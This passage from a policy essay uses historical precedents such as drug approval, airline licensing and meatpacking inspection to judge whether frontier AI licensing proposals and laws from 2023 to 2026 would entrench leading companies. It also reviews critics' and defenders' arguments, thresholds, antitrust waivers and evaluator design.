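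S = 1 ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)

where s is their uncertainty at the start and σ² measures how erratic the test results are. Suppose that σ² is 12 and that officials approve a promising drug once S falls to 1. If s is 4 for an unknown company, the review takes nine months. If s is 2 for a familiar company, it takes six. The full model also takes account of how dangerous the drug appears. A familiar company can still get a faster decision when its safety record is somewhat worse than average, because officials at least know what to expect.

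The first drug for a disease also has an advantage over later ones, because more patients are waiting for it. Suppose 10,000 people have an untreatable illness, and each new drug helps half of those who still need one. The first drug helps 5,000 people, while an equally good second drug helps only 2,500 more. Carpenter assumes that patients stop pressing the FDA once they have a treatment that works, so officials have less reason to hurry the second drug. Large companies benefit if they tend to enter new markets first. A much better second drug can overcome the disadvantage.

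The model shows only that such an advantage is possible without capture. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, looked for it in data on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Familiarity and early entry accounted for as much as 70 per cent of large companies' advantage in approval times. Measures such as lobbying budgets showed no consistent sign that political influence mattered, but a lobbying budget is a crude measure, and at least 30 per cent of the advantage remained unexplained. The study also covers only the time the FDA took to decide, not the cost of the tests the law required.

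If Carpenter is right, replacing officials who are too close to the industry would not remove the advantage. His work also helps explain why he and Moss want evidence of intent before anyone alleges capture.

### What a list of examples leaves out

The drug laws show that companies can gain an advantage over competitors from regulation they didn't ask for, and that asking for it doesn't guarantee one. The straight-whiskey distillers asked for the 1906 law and gained nothing lasting from it. The drug manufacturers fought Kefauver's bill, yet the largest apparently profited from the law that followed. The evidence from the 1930s is less useful here, because many of the loudest opponents then sold patent medicines and were not the research companies that gained after 1962.

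Large firms may still gain more often from laws they requested than from laws they opposed. A list of industries that asked to be regulated cannot show whether they do, because it leaves out the industries that opposed regulation. Suppose Congress has passed 100 regulatory laws, of which industries requested 20 and opposed 80, and large firms gained from 12 of the 20. A critic could cite those 12 laws however often large firms gained from the other 80. If they gained from 48 of the 80, they gained 60 per cent of the time whether they had asked or not. If they gained from only 16, the rate for the laws they opposed was 20 per cent, and an industry's request would be a real warning sign.

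Such a list also tends to leave out industries that asked for a law and never got one, since there is no law to remember. Adding drug approval does not fix this, because one counterexample cannot show how common such cases are. To find the rate, researchers would need to choose a sample of laws without knowing who gained from them, and record consistently who had asked for each one. The drug makers of the 1930s would be hard to classify, because they opposed one bill while drafting others.

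## How critics and defenders of AI licensing have used these precedents

Critics began citing precedents against AI licensing on 16 May 2023, the day Sam Altman proposed it to the Senate. They started with licensed occupations and later added airlines, meatpackers, railroads and the industry codes of the New Deal. Defenders have cited aircraft, medicines and banking in response. Most of the history on both sides is roughly accurate, but it may have little bearing on a proposal that works differently from the old laws.

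### The arguments of 2023

National Review called occupational licensing "a great way to block competition" and said that successful practitioners often demand tougher requirements for newcomers. History supports this criticism, since trade associations drafted many of the licensing laws, but the comparison with Altman is weaker. A barber who was exempt from a new examination could profit from the exemption for the rest of his career. National Review pointed out that OpenAI had built ChatGPT without a licence, but an exemption for a 2023 model would have lost its value once better models appeared. Altman's proposal would also have required OpenAI to put its powerful new models through the tests, so the company would have gained mainly by being able to afford them.

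The economist Joshua Gans wrote the next day that he shared some of Senator Durbin's surprise, because it was "rare for companies to call for their own regulation". But he called a licence "about as classic a restriction on entry as you can get". Gans expected successful startups to choose between seeking a licence and selling to a company that already had one, and he expected many to sell, probably at a price that suited the buyer. He thought the FDA had produced the same relationship between biotechnology startups and large drug companies.

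Small drug companies lost the most from the 1962 amendments, so the precedent is evidence of what licensing might do to AI startups. But because the drug industry had fought that law, the precedent is not evidence of why Altman asked for licensing. Gans preferred that AI companies simply register and then pay for any harm they caused.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists to AI, saying the big AI companies were the bootleggers and wanted a cartel (Confino, 2023, in Fortune). Yandle's story describes a real kind of alliance, but Andreessen invests in startups, so he also had money at stake in whether Congress acted.

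Andreessen later said Biden administration officials had told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" and that he should not fund AI startups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes him. If his account is accurate, it is evidence of what officials intended, which most of the historical cases lack. But he was paraphrasing private meetings, and the article cites no other witness.

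Other critics relied on theory. OpEdNews (2023) wrote that Stigler's 1971 paper "destroyed" the idea that regulations arise solely to correct market failures. That overstates the paper's achievement, because its two tests could not distinguish Stigler's theory from the one he wanted to replace. In Econlib, Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro drew on the economist Don Lavoie, who saw central planning as a way for the leaders of major industries to protect themselves from competition. They argued that the cost of building a model already made entering the market difficult and that regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible".

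Their own figures suggest that the cost of a safety test would be a minor part of the problem. They estimate that OpenAI needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which cost about $40,000 each. A newcomer that bought 20,000 would spend $800 million, and a $1 million audit would add about 0.1 per cent. A long delay or a refusal would hurt the newcomer far more.

Altman answered the complaint about startups by saying that the rules should apply only above "a threshold of capabilities". According to AIwire's *Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023), he did not make clear where the threshold would be. Smaller companies disagreed about the idea. Alex Ratner, head of Snorkel AI, called it "self-serving, designed to reserve AI for a chosen few", while Florian Douetteau, head of the software company Dataiku, applauded it. A threshold would spare startups with modest models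 but would not help those trying to catch up with OpenAI, which were the kind Gans was worried about.

### The airline board, the meatpackers and the railroads

The argument revived after Dario Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. Two days later, the columnist Timothy Carney replied to Rahm Emanuel's claim that no industry had ever asked for regulation. Carney wrote that some people assume out of ignorance that big business always wants to be left alone, but that Emanuel knew better. The broadcasters' resolution of 1925 is enough to disprove Emanuel's historical claim.

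A week later Carney went further, calling big business the father of the AI rules. That is only partly true. On 4 September, eight days before Amodei's essay, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a ban would stop the leading companies from building what they are racing to build.

Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, wrote in Townhall that the airlines had taken control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which "in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier". The quoted claim is correct if "trunk carrier" has its narrow meaning, though the Board did admit dozens of smaller airlines. But Congress had told the Board from the start to refuse routes the public did not need, so the airlines did not have to take control of it to keep rivals out.

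Erickson then objected that audits favour large AI companies over startups. The Board's record does little to support this, because it turned away airlines that could have afforded any audit. His own example also weakens the argument. He named Meta as the competitor most exposed to the rules, but by his own figures Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in a year, while Anthropic had lost at least $10 billion since 2021. Meta could therefore pay for an audit more easily. Limits on open models, which anyone can download and run, would be a greater threat to Meta than audits. Erickson added that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had written nearly all of the column.

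Ann Coulter wrote in The American Conservative that airlines had warned from 1938 to 1978 that competition would make planes crash, and that fatal crashes had instead fallen sharply since deregulation. Crashes did become much rarer, but Congress repealed only the controls on routes and fares and kept the safety rules. The record is good evidence for Coulter's main point, that incumbents should not be allowed to keep out qualified rivals, but it does not show that an industry is safe without inspectors.

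Malone News brought the meatpackers into the debate. It correctly reported that the big Chicago firms supported federal inspection and fought mainly over who would pay for it. It then compared them with the AI companies, arguing that large firms can absorb the cost of regulation. But the packers had tried to avoid that cost altogether, and taxpayers paid for the inspectors. Malone News relied on Patrick Newman's history but left out his judgment that most of the packers' lobbying was defensive. By that comparison, Amodei's essay could also be read as an attempt to shape rules that he expected Congress to pass anyway.

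Commentators have used the railroads to make opposite points. PJ Media said that the railroads had used federal regulation "to guarantee their profits". Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, treated the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 as a restraint on the railroads, because it required reasonable rates and banned discrimination. The Act was a compromise, and each writer describes one side of it. It gave the railroads the ban they wanted on secret discounts but denied them pools, which were agreements to divide traffic or revenue among competitors.

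### The charge that the companies want a cartel

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, answered Amodei and Altman on 13 September without relying on history. He told them to slow down if they were frightened, since Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly" at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. In his post, printed by Townhall (2026), he accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He wrote that making their preferred rules a condition of slowing down would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

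Suppose three AI companies each spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up with one another. If one cuts its spending to $6 billion, it saves $4 billion but falls behind. If all three make the same cut together, each saves as much and none falls behind the others. A fourth company that kept spending could overtake them, so they would want a law that covered it too. Amodei gave much the same reason for preferring regulation to voluntary agreement, saying that regulation covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

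Companies that wanted to raise their profits would ask for regulation, and so would companies that feared their own models. The kind of limit they ask for might help to tell them apart. A cap on model capability would let rivals catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If every company had to slow down by the same proportion, the leaders would stay ahead.

Sacks was too quick to dismiss the antitrust problem. A company may slow down on its own, but an agreement between competitors to do so can be illegal. According to OpEdNews' *Big AI*, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) on 18 September, claiming the companies had colluded to slow AI's progress. The suit suggests the companies had a reason to ask for legal protection, though it does not prove collusion.

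The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* supplied the history that Sacks had left out. During the Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that trade associations should keep prices up with the government's help. His plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, which had given truckers their code. The article compares the plan's minimum of 50 employees with a threshold for frontier AI. But that minimum is the least cartel-like part of Swope's plan, because it leaves small firms free to undercut the cartel.

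The article also likens Amodei's wish to verify each company's safety commitments to the railroads' wish for published rates, which exposed any cartel member that secretly cut its prices. The comparison fits commitments to slow down, because an inspector who checks the pace of development would also catch a company that went faster than agreed. It fits less well for a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, since the result does not necessarily show how fast the company is developing its models.

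Airlines offer a closer parallel that these critics did not use. With fares fixed, airlines spent their profits on extra flights and new planes, and the Civil Aeronautics Board later let them agree on a few cuts in flights. AI companies compete similarly, by spending on better models. The American Conservative points out that slowing down together would let loss-making companies cut this spending without fear that a rival would overtake them.

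Critics also doubt the independence of the outside evaluators Amodei wants. Sacks wrote that METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative reports that Open Philanthropy has funded METR, and that Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Boeing is a better precedent for this concern than the airline board, because Boeing paid the engineers who approved its designs on the government's behalf. The danger was that those engineers would be lenient towards Boeing, which would not in itself keep newcomers out.

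### Replies from supporters of regulation

Goble accepts that big companies have long used regulation to benefit themselves, but argues that this doesn't settle whether the danger is real. "A real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist", she writes. The history of meat inspection supports her argument, since the big packers probably gained from the 1906 Act while inspectors were condemning hundreds of thousands of diseased cattle.

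This also answers Coulter, who mocked people for saying that AI companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves but can be trusted when they ask for regulation. The two claims are consistent if somebody else writes the rules. Noah (2026) took that position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calling Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed but warning readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future had made a similar argument.

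People outside the companies have also asked for similar rules, including Gary Marcus in 2023. In 2026, a New York Times article by Dean Ball, who had worked in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, called for mandatory audits by "independent expert bodies overseen by the government". The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* dismissed the article as a corporate memo because Buchanan is an outside adviser to Anthropic. That is a good reason to discount his support, but The Dossier gave no comparable reason to discount Ball's.

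Erickson and Malone News extend the suspicion to the wider safety movement. They report that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two early investors in Anthropic, have directed large sums to groups that warn about AI. Legislators should know about this funding when such a group testifies. But a rich person who feared AI might well fund those groups and also invest in a company that promised to be careful, and the donations alone cannot show whether the fear or the investment came first. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) lists Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna among the supporters of AI rules and accuses them of helping the corporations they usually attack. In Yandle's terms, the two would be Baptists, and they can be right about the harm even if the bootleggers profit.

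Among defenders, Amodei called in mid-2026 for binding regulation like that of cars, airplanes and drugs, modeled on agencies such as the FAA, according to the L.A. Times. He also thought the most powerful systems might soon look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes that line as a sign that his fears conveniently crush his competition. A nuclear model would be much harder on newcomers than an aviation one, because governments restrict who may hold nuclear material at all.

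Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences in many US states. The comparison doesn't support an accusation of cartel-building, because a driving test certifies competence without limiting the number of drivers. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge of capture, because air travel also grew enormously while the Civil Aeronautics Board was keeping out new trunk carriers.

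Aviation and medicines are better evidence that a government can test dangerous products without limiting how many companies sell them. But both are imperfect models, as the 737 MAX crashes and the losses of small drug companies after 1962 show.

Two writers preferred precedents from finance. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, compared today's AI companies with the largely unregulated financial industry of the 1930s. The comparison suits the stock market better than the banks, because the Federal Reserve had existed since 1913, although according to the L.A. Times column it lacked effective oversight of banking until 1935. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, drew on the same industry to warn that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. His warning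 applies to the voluntary part of Amodei's plan.

The National's *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new* (2026) tried to explain the companies' request using the work of the economist Arthur Pigou. A factory's smoke harms neighbours whom the factory does not compensate, and AI could likewise harm people outside the company that built it. This is a sound reason for a government to act, but it poorly explains why a company would ask it to, because the harm falls on others.

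Sacks, Gans and Erickson would rather make companies pay for harm through the courts. Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Erickson's only evidence was that Amodei's essay did not mention liability, which is not the same as asking for immunity. Liability also works less well for the largest dangers, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $300 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, the victims could recover less than a third of their losses, and the company would have had too little reason to be careful.

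### Research on capture in AI policy

Some commentators were still surprised by the companies' request after these arguments had been made. On 2 December 2026, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios wrote that most businesses had fought limits on competition "since the dawn of capitalism", but Anthropic and OpenAI were now begging for them. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted them and added that perhaps the companies only wanted to "block new competitors".

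Lobbying records suggest that such requests are common. Klement's *Companies don't always oppose regulation* summarises a study by the economists Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger of American companies' lobbying from 1999 to 2020. About two-thirds of the lobbying reports with a clear position supported a regulation. Larger companies and those with a larger market share were more supportive. This is much better evidence than a list of famous cases, because nobody chose the reports for their outcomes. But backing a mild bill to head off a stricter one would presumably also count as support, so the figure does not show how often companies want a law to exist.

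The Cato Institute cites a study by the economist Singla, who found that large firms oppose regulation in general but push for rules that hurt small firms. Singla attributed 31 to 37 per cent of the recent rise in large American companies' market power to increased regulation. The study seems to disagree with the earlier one on whether big companies usually support regulation, but both found that a company's size affects which rules it supports. Neither result is specific to AI.

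Researchers who have studied AI policy itself worry at least as much about too little regulation. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues published interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no rules, weak rules, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems get attention. The study did not measure how often industry influence succeeds.

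The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for regulation, argues that in 2023, talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. It also notes that in fifteen months Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision.

Amazon's lobbying in Washington state shows how a company can weaken a law without blocking it. Popular Information's *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* (2026) retells a 2021 Reuters report on a state bill to regulate biometric data such as face scans and voice recordings. According to Reuters, lobbyists for Amazon and other firms persuaded lawmakers to insert the lobbyists' wording, often verbatim. The final law exempted voice recordings, which Amazon's Alexa assistant collects. According to an internal document, the revised bill would have "little,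 if any, direct impact on Amazon's practices". This resembles the packers' work on Beveridge's bill more than the broadcasters' request for licences.

AI companies are also spending against each other. According to Malone News, a political committee funded by AI billionaires spent over $1 million attacking Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had cosponsored New York's AI safety law, while Anthropic's political arm spent $450,000 defending him. Stigler's theory suggests the industry will get what it wants, but it does not predict which part of a divided industry will win.

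*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers and the companies they may regulate. As a new industry grows, it becomes a more powerful interest group. Legislators who wait until the harms are clear will know better what to regulate, but they will face a stronger lobby.

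## Proposed frontier AI rules compared with the historical licences

A rule's effect on competition depends on its terms, whatever the AI executives' motives. Officials kept newcomers out of airlines and trucking by finding that the public did not need another company. Neither the main proposals since 2023 nor the frontier AI laws in Illinois and the European Union would let officials reject an AI company on that ground. Rules without such a test can still favour the leading companies, as drug approval has done.

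### The main proposals and laws

Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency was the closest to the historical licences in form, but he gave the Senate only an outline, and Congress did not act on it.

In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules modelled on the FAA, and his company, Anthropic, published a more detailed framework (Anthropic 2026). The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would review the results. Enforcement options include letting an agency fine a developer or stop it releasing more models.

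On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants officials to be able to stop the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. He also wants a company to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day wait.

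Demis Hassabis prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that companies at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

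Altman and Musk both called Hassabis's plan thoughtful, and even David Sacks saw merit in it, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that within three days Bloomberg reported the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

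Amodei's September essay combined two ideas that raise different questions about competition. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work in their offices, which a company can do without consulting anyone. He also wanted companies to coordinate on limits to development, if necessary with "waivers of antitrust restrictions", a phrase that Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* quotes from a footnote.

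Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. From 2028 these large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough, according to WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

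The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one. Companies with models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

| Question | 2023 licensing agency | FAA-style rules (Anthropic) | FINRA-style body (Hassabis) | Embedded evaluators and antitrust waiver | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
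|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Not enacted | Proposal | Proposal | Evaluators voluntary, waiver only proposed | Law, audits from 2028 | In force |
| Can officials refuse a qualified developer? | Apparently not | No | No | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Is there a cap on numbers? | No | No | No | No, but companies might limit computing power | No | No |
| Who sets the standard? | The agency | Congress and an agency | The new body | Companies and evaluators | The developer, within the law's outline | EU law and the European Commission |
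| Are existing models exempt? | Not settled | No | Not settled | No | From reports, unless modified | Until August 2027 |
| Who pays? | Not settled | Developers, taxpayers or a common fund | Mostly the industry | The company or donors | The developer | The developer |
| What is the threshold? | Capability, not defined | 10²⁵ operations, plus revenue or spending | Benchmark scores | None | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
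| How are open-weight models treated? | Under a separate framework | Same rules | Same rules at the frontier | Not settled | Same rules | Fewer duties, except for systemic risk |
| May competitors coordinate? | Not proposed | They may share reports of attempts to copy models | On a slowdown, through the body | Yes, with a waiver | No exemption | No exemption |

The comparison with the FAA is loose. Boeing cannot deliver an airliner until the FAA has certified it, but under Anthropic's framework a company could release a model without a certificate. The agency would step in only after a violation, such as an evaluator finding a significant risk of catastrophe. The compulsory version of Hassabis's plan is closer to aviation regulation.

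In Illinois, the developer writes the safety framework that its auditor checks, so a company can make the audit easier by promising less. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic already keeps one framework to satisfy California's law and another that it takes seriously. A law that lets developers write their own frameworks is more likely to be too lenient than to keep newcomers out.

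No AI company gets the permanent exemption that truckers received in 1935 and cigarette makers in 2009. The EU's two-year delay comes closest, but it is probably worth little because a leading company's model from mid-2025 will be badly out of date by August 2027.

### A start-up that grows past the threshold

Illinois requires a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $400 million a year to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. Anthropic's framework would not cover the start-up if it spent less than $1 billion a year on research and development. If the start-up earned $600 million the next year, it would have the same duties as the leading developers from then on.

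If those duties cost $10 million a year, they would take 1.7 per cent of the start-up's revenue, compared with 0.02 per cent for a company with revenue of $50 billion. A start-up would still have little reason to stay below the threshold. At a profit margin of 20 per cent, a company just below it could recover the $10 million by adding $50 million in sales, an increase of about 10 per cent, which a successful AI company might manage in a few months.

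The result changes if outside evaluation becomes much more expensive. Anthropic's contract with Accenture comes to $200 million a year, equal to a third of the start-up's revenue. These laws do not require anyone to spend that much, but if officials came to regard the leading companies' arrangements as normal, the start-up would be in serious trouble.

A start-up can also cross some thresholds before it has customers. Anthropic's framework would cover a start-up with no sales if it spent over $1 billion a year on research. Hassabis would consider only the model's benchmark performance. The Washington Examiner objects that a ten-person start-up could not comply with complicated rules. This is a fair objection to a benchmark threshold but not to a $500 million revenue threshold, though ten people are unlikely to build a frontier model.

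Reviews before release take time as well as money. Suppose the start-up's new model would lead the market for four months before a larger rival overtook it. If officials take 30 days to review every model, the rival is delayed too, so the start-up keeps its four-month lead and loses only what it spends on staff and rented chips while it waits. But if officials clear the rival's model in ten days because they know the company well, the start-up also loses 20 days of its lead.

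Thresholds based on computing power also cover more models over time. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Without its revenue test, the Illinois law would gradually place its heaviest duties on companies far from the frontier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating large developers rather than particular models, partly because definitions based on a model's characteristics soon go out of date.

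A revenue threshold reduces safety because it exempts small companies, whose models can also be dangerous. Anthropic nevertheless raised the threshold it favours from about $100 million in July 2025, as PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reported, to $500 million a year later. The change would exempt more medium-sized companies, though the duties Anthropic proposed had also become heavier.

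### Open-weight models

A company that runs its model only on its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once a company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, users can remove the filters and nobody can recall the copies. The same rule can therefore affect these two kinds of company very differently.

Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would judge the risk that remains after a company's safeguards. A closed model might then get a better result than an equally capable open one, because users cannot remove the closed model's safeguards. That difference in risk is real, but the rule could also keep out open models, which The American Conservative thinks may be the greatest long-term challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI.

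Illinois addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to protect only unreleased weights from theft, so publishing a model does not break the rule. A small laboratory that gives its models away may also earn too little to need an audit, but Meta's total revenue is far above the threshold.

Hassabis would apply the same tests to open and closed frontier models from any country, and would put representatives of open-source developers on the new body's board. Enforcement would be uneven, since officials can fine an American company but cannot easily stop Americans from downloading weights a foreign company has put online. American open-weight developers could therefore lose business to foreign ones without much gain in safety.

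### Antitrust exemptions and the pace of development

American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, including those that simply restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI development could fall into the first group, where a safety justification would probably not make it legal. The firm thinks companies would face less legal risk if they jointly paid for safety research while each decided its own timetable.

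The companies were worried about antitrust before Amodei's essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reported concern inside the laboratories that working with competitors could attract scrutiny. In December 2024, the government added to the uncertainty by withdrawing its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. It had not replaced them when aicentral described the gap in *The “Safety” Cartel*.

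Officials doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest ones.

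There are narrower options. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and the agencies could say the same about information on dangerous behaviour in AI models. Lawfare suggests guidance promising to properly weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety research. Neither step would let companies agree on how fast to develop their models.

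Broad antitrust exemptions have a poor record. In 1948 Congress let railroads and truckers set rates jointly if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved, which amounted to legal price-fixing. The Civil Aeronautics Board also let airlines agree to cut some flights.

If the government imposed the slowdown, companies would not need to agree on it, but its effect on competition would depend on which companies it bound. Suppose the leading company finishes a model on 1 January and a rival matches it on 1 March. If a 90-day wait covers only models that advance the frontier, the leader cannot use its model to build a successor until 1 April, while the rival can start on 1 March. If the wait covers both models, the rival must wait until 30 May, and the leader keeps its two-month lead. Anthropic's 14-day trial covers models that advance the frontier. Amodei's proposed law would cover companies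 at or near the frontier, so its effect on rivals would depend on how officials defined a large improvement.

### How the rules could entrench the leaders

The power to stop training poses a greater risk of capture than the audit fee, because a company that cannot train a frontier model cannot compete at the frontier at all. Under Amodei's November principles, officials could block training if a company's safety and security did not match its model's capabilities. Somebody would have to decide what level of security is enough, and the obvious examples would come from the leading companies.

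Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers that few employees can access. If a regulator made that the standard, even an honest and competent start-up that rents shared computers might fall short unless it built its own.

The companies could also influence the tests. Hassabis expects the new body to develop its first tests in consultation with the frontier laboratories, which would provide most of its funding. aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model can pass it. Even companies acting in good faith could have this influence, because engineers naturally test for the problems they have seen in their own models.

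A shortage of evaluators might do the most harm. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, that have not yet settled who will pay them. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". If the law requires an evaluation and the few competent evaluators are busy with the leading developers, a start-up will have to wait. Small meatpackers had the same trouble after 1906, because the government could decide that a plant did not justify an inspector even if it was clean.

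The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's federal proposal. The proposal detailed how federal law would override state laws, but was much less specific about how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds and who would do the assessing. Officials would have to settle those questions later, when the companies would know more about the subject than anyone else.

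### Why they might not

On the other side of the argument, chips cost far more than an evaluation is likely to. Most companies far too small to afford an evaluation are exempt.

The leading AI developers would also be the first to face an evaluator's objection or an order to stop, because their models reach each new level of capability before anyone else's. An airline that already had a certificate lost nothing when the Civil Aeronautics Board refused another applicant, but Anthropic would have to pass evaluation again with every major model. Anthropic also says that complying with the rules should not protect it from lawsuits.

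Without published rules, AI companies may still face regulation case by case. Axios reported that fears about cyber attacks had already forced federal officials to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, over models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company with good contacts in Washington is likely to fare better under improvised decisions than an unknown one. With published rules, a start-up would at least know what it had to do, and a favourable report from a respected evaluator might help it win cautious customers.

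The second case is stronger for the laws in Illinois and the EU, neither of which requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. The first case is stronger for a power to stop training, because nobody has yet written the standard a newcomer would have to meet. An antitrust exemption for agreements on pace would be riskier still. Any federal rules were still hypothetical at the end of November, when *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal legislation as largely stalled. But Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January.

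### Designs meant to limit the risk

**Published criteria.** Aircraft makers know in advance which rules a design must meet, while radio applicants faced an undefined "public interest" test. Anthropic suggests that the agency act only on a list of specified violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. But one item on the list is a finding of "significant risk", and evaluators could disagree about what that means. AI tests also have to stay partly secret, or companies will train their models to pass them. Hassabis wants the new body to write its own secret tests eventually, which would reduce the advantage of the companies that helped with the first ones.

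Until Congress ended the practice in 1962, new drugs were approved automatically if officials had not ruled within a set period of at most 180 days. A deadline protects a start-up only if missing it has consequences for the application or the agency, but automatic approval would be risky for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Refunding the company's fees or giving it the right to a quick court hearing would be safer. Amodei's deadline of 60 to 90 days gives newcomers less certainty because the agency could extend it.

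Rejected radio and airline applicants could appeal to the courts, but established airlines also used hearings and lawsuits to hold newcomers back. Anthropic proposes fast court review for developers challenging a penalty, and in one version of the proposal the agency would have to win in court before imposing any penalty. Newcomers would benefit if competitors could submit evidence about safety but could not appeal another developer's approval.

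Many licensing boards that set standards for a trade consisted largely of people already in it, and the New York Stock Exchange, which regulated its own members under federal supervision, fixed their commissions until 1975. Hassabis's board would include independent experts, but it matters more whether they could outvote the companies. Boeing chose and paid its own reviewers. Anthropic suggests instead paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning the best ones to companies at random, so that a company could not choose a lenient one.

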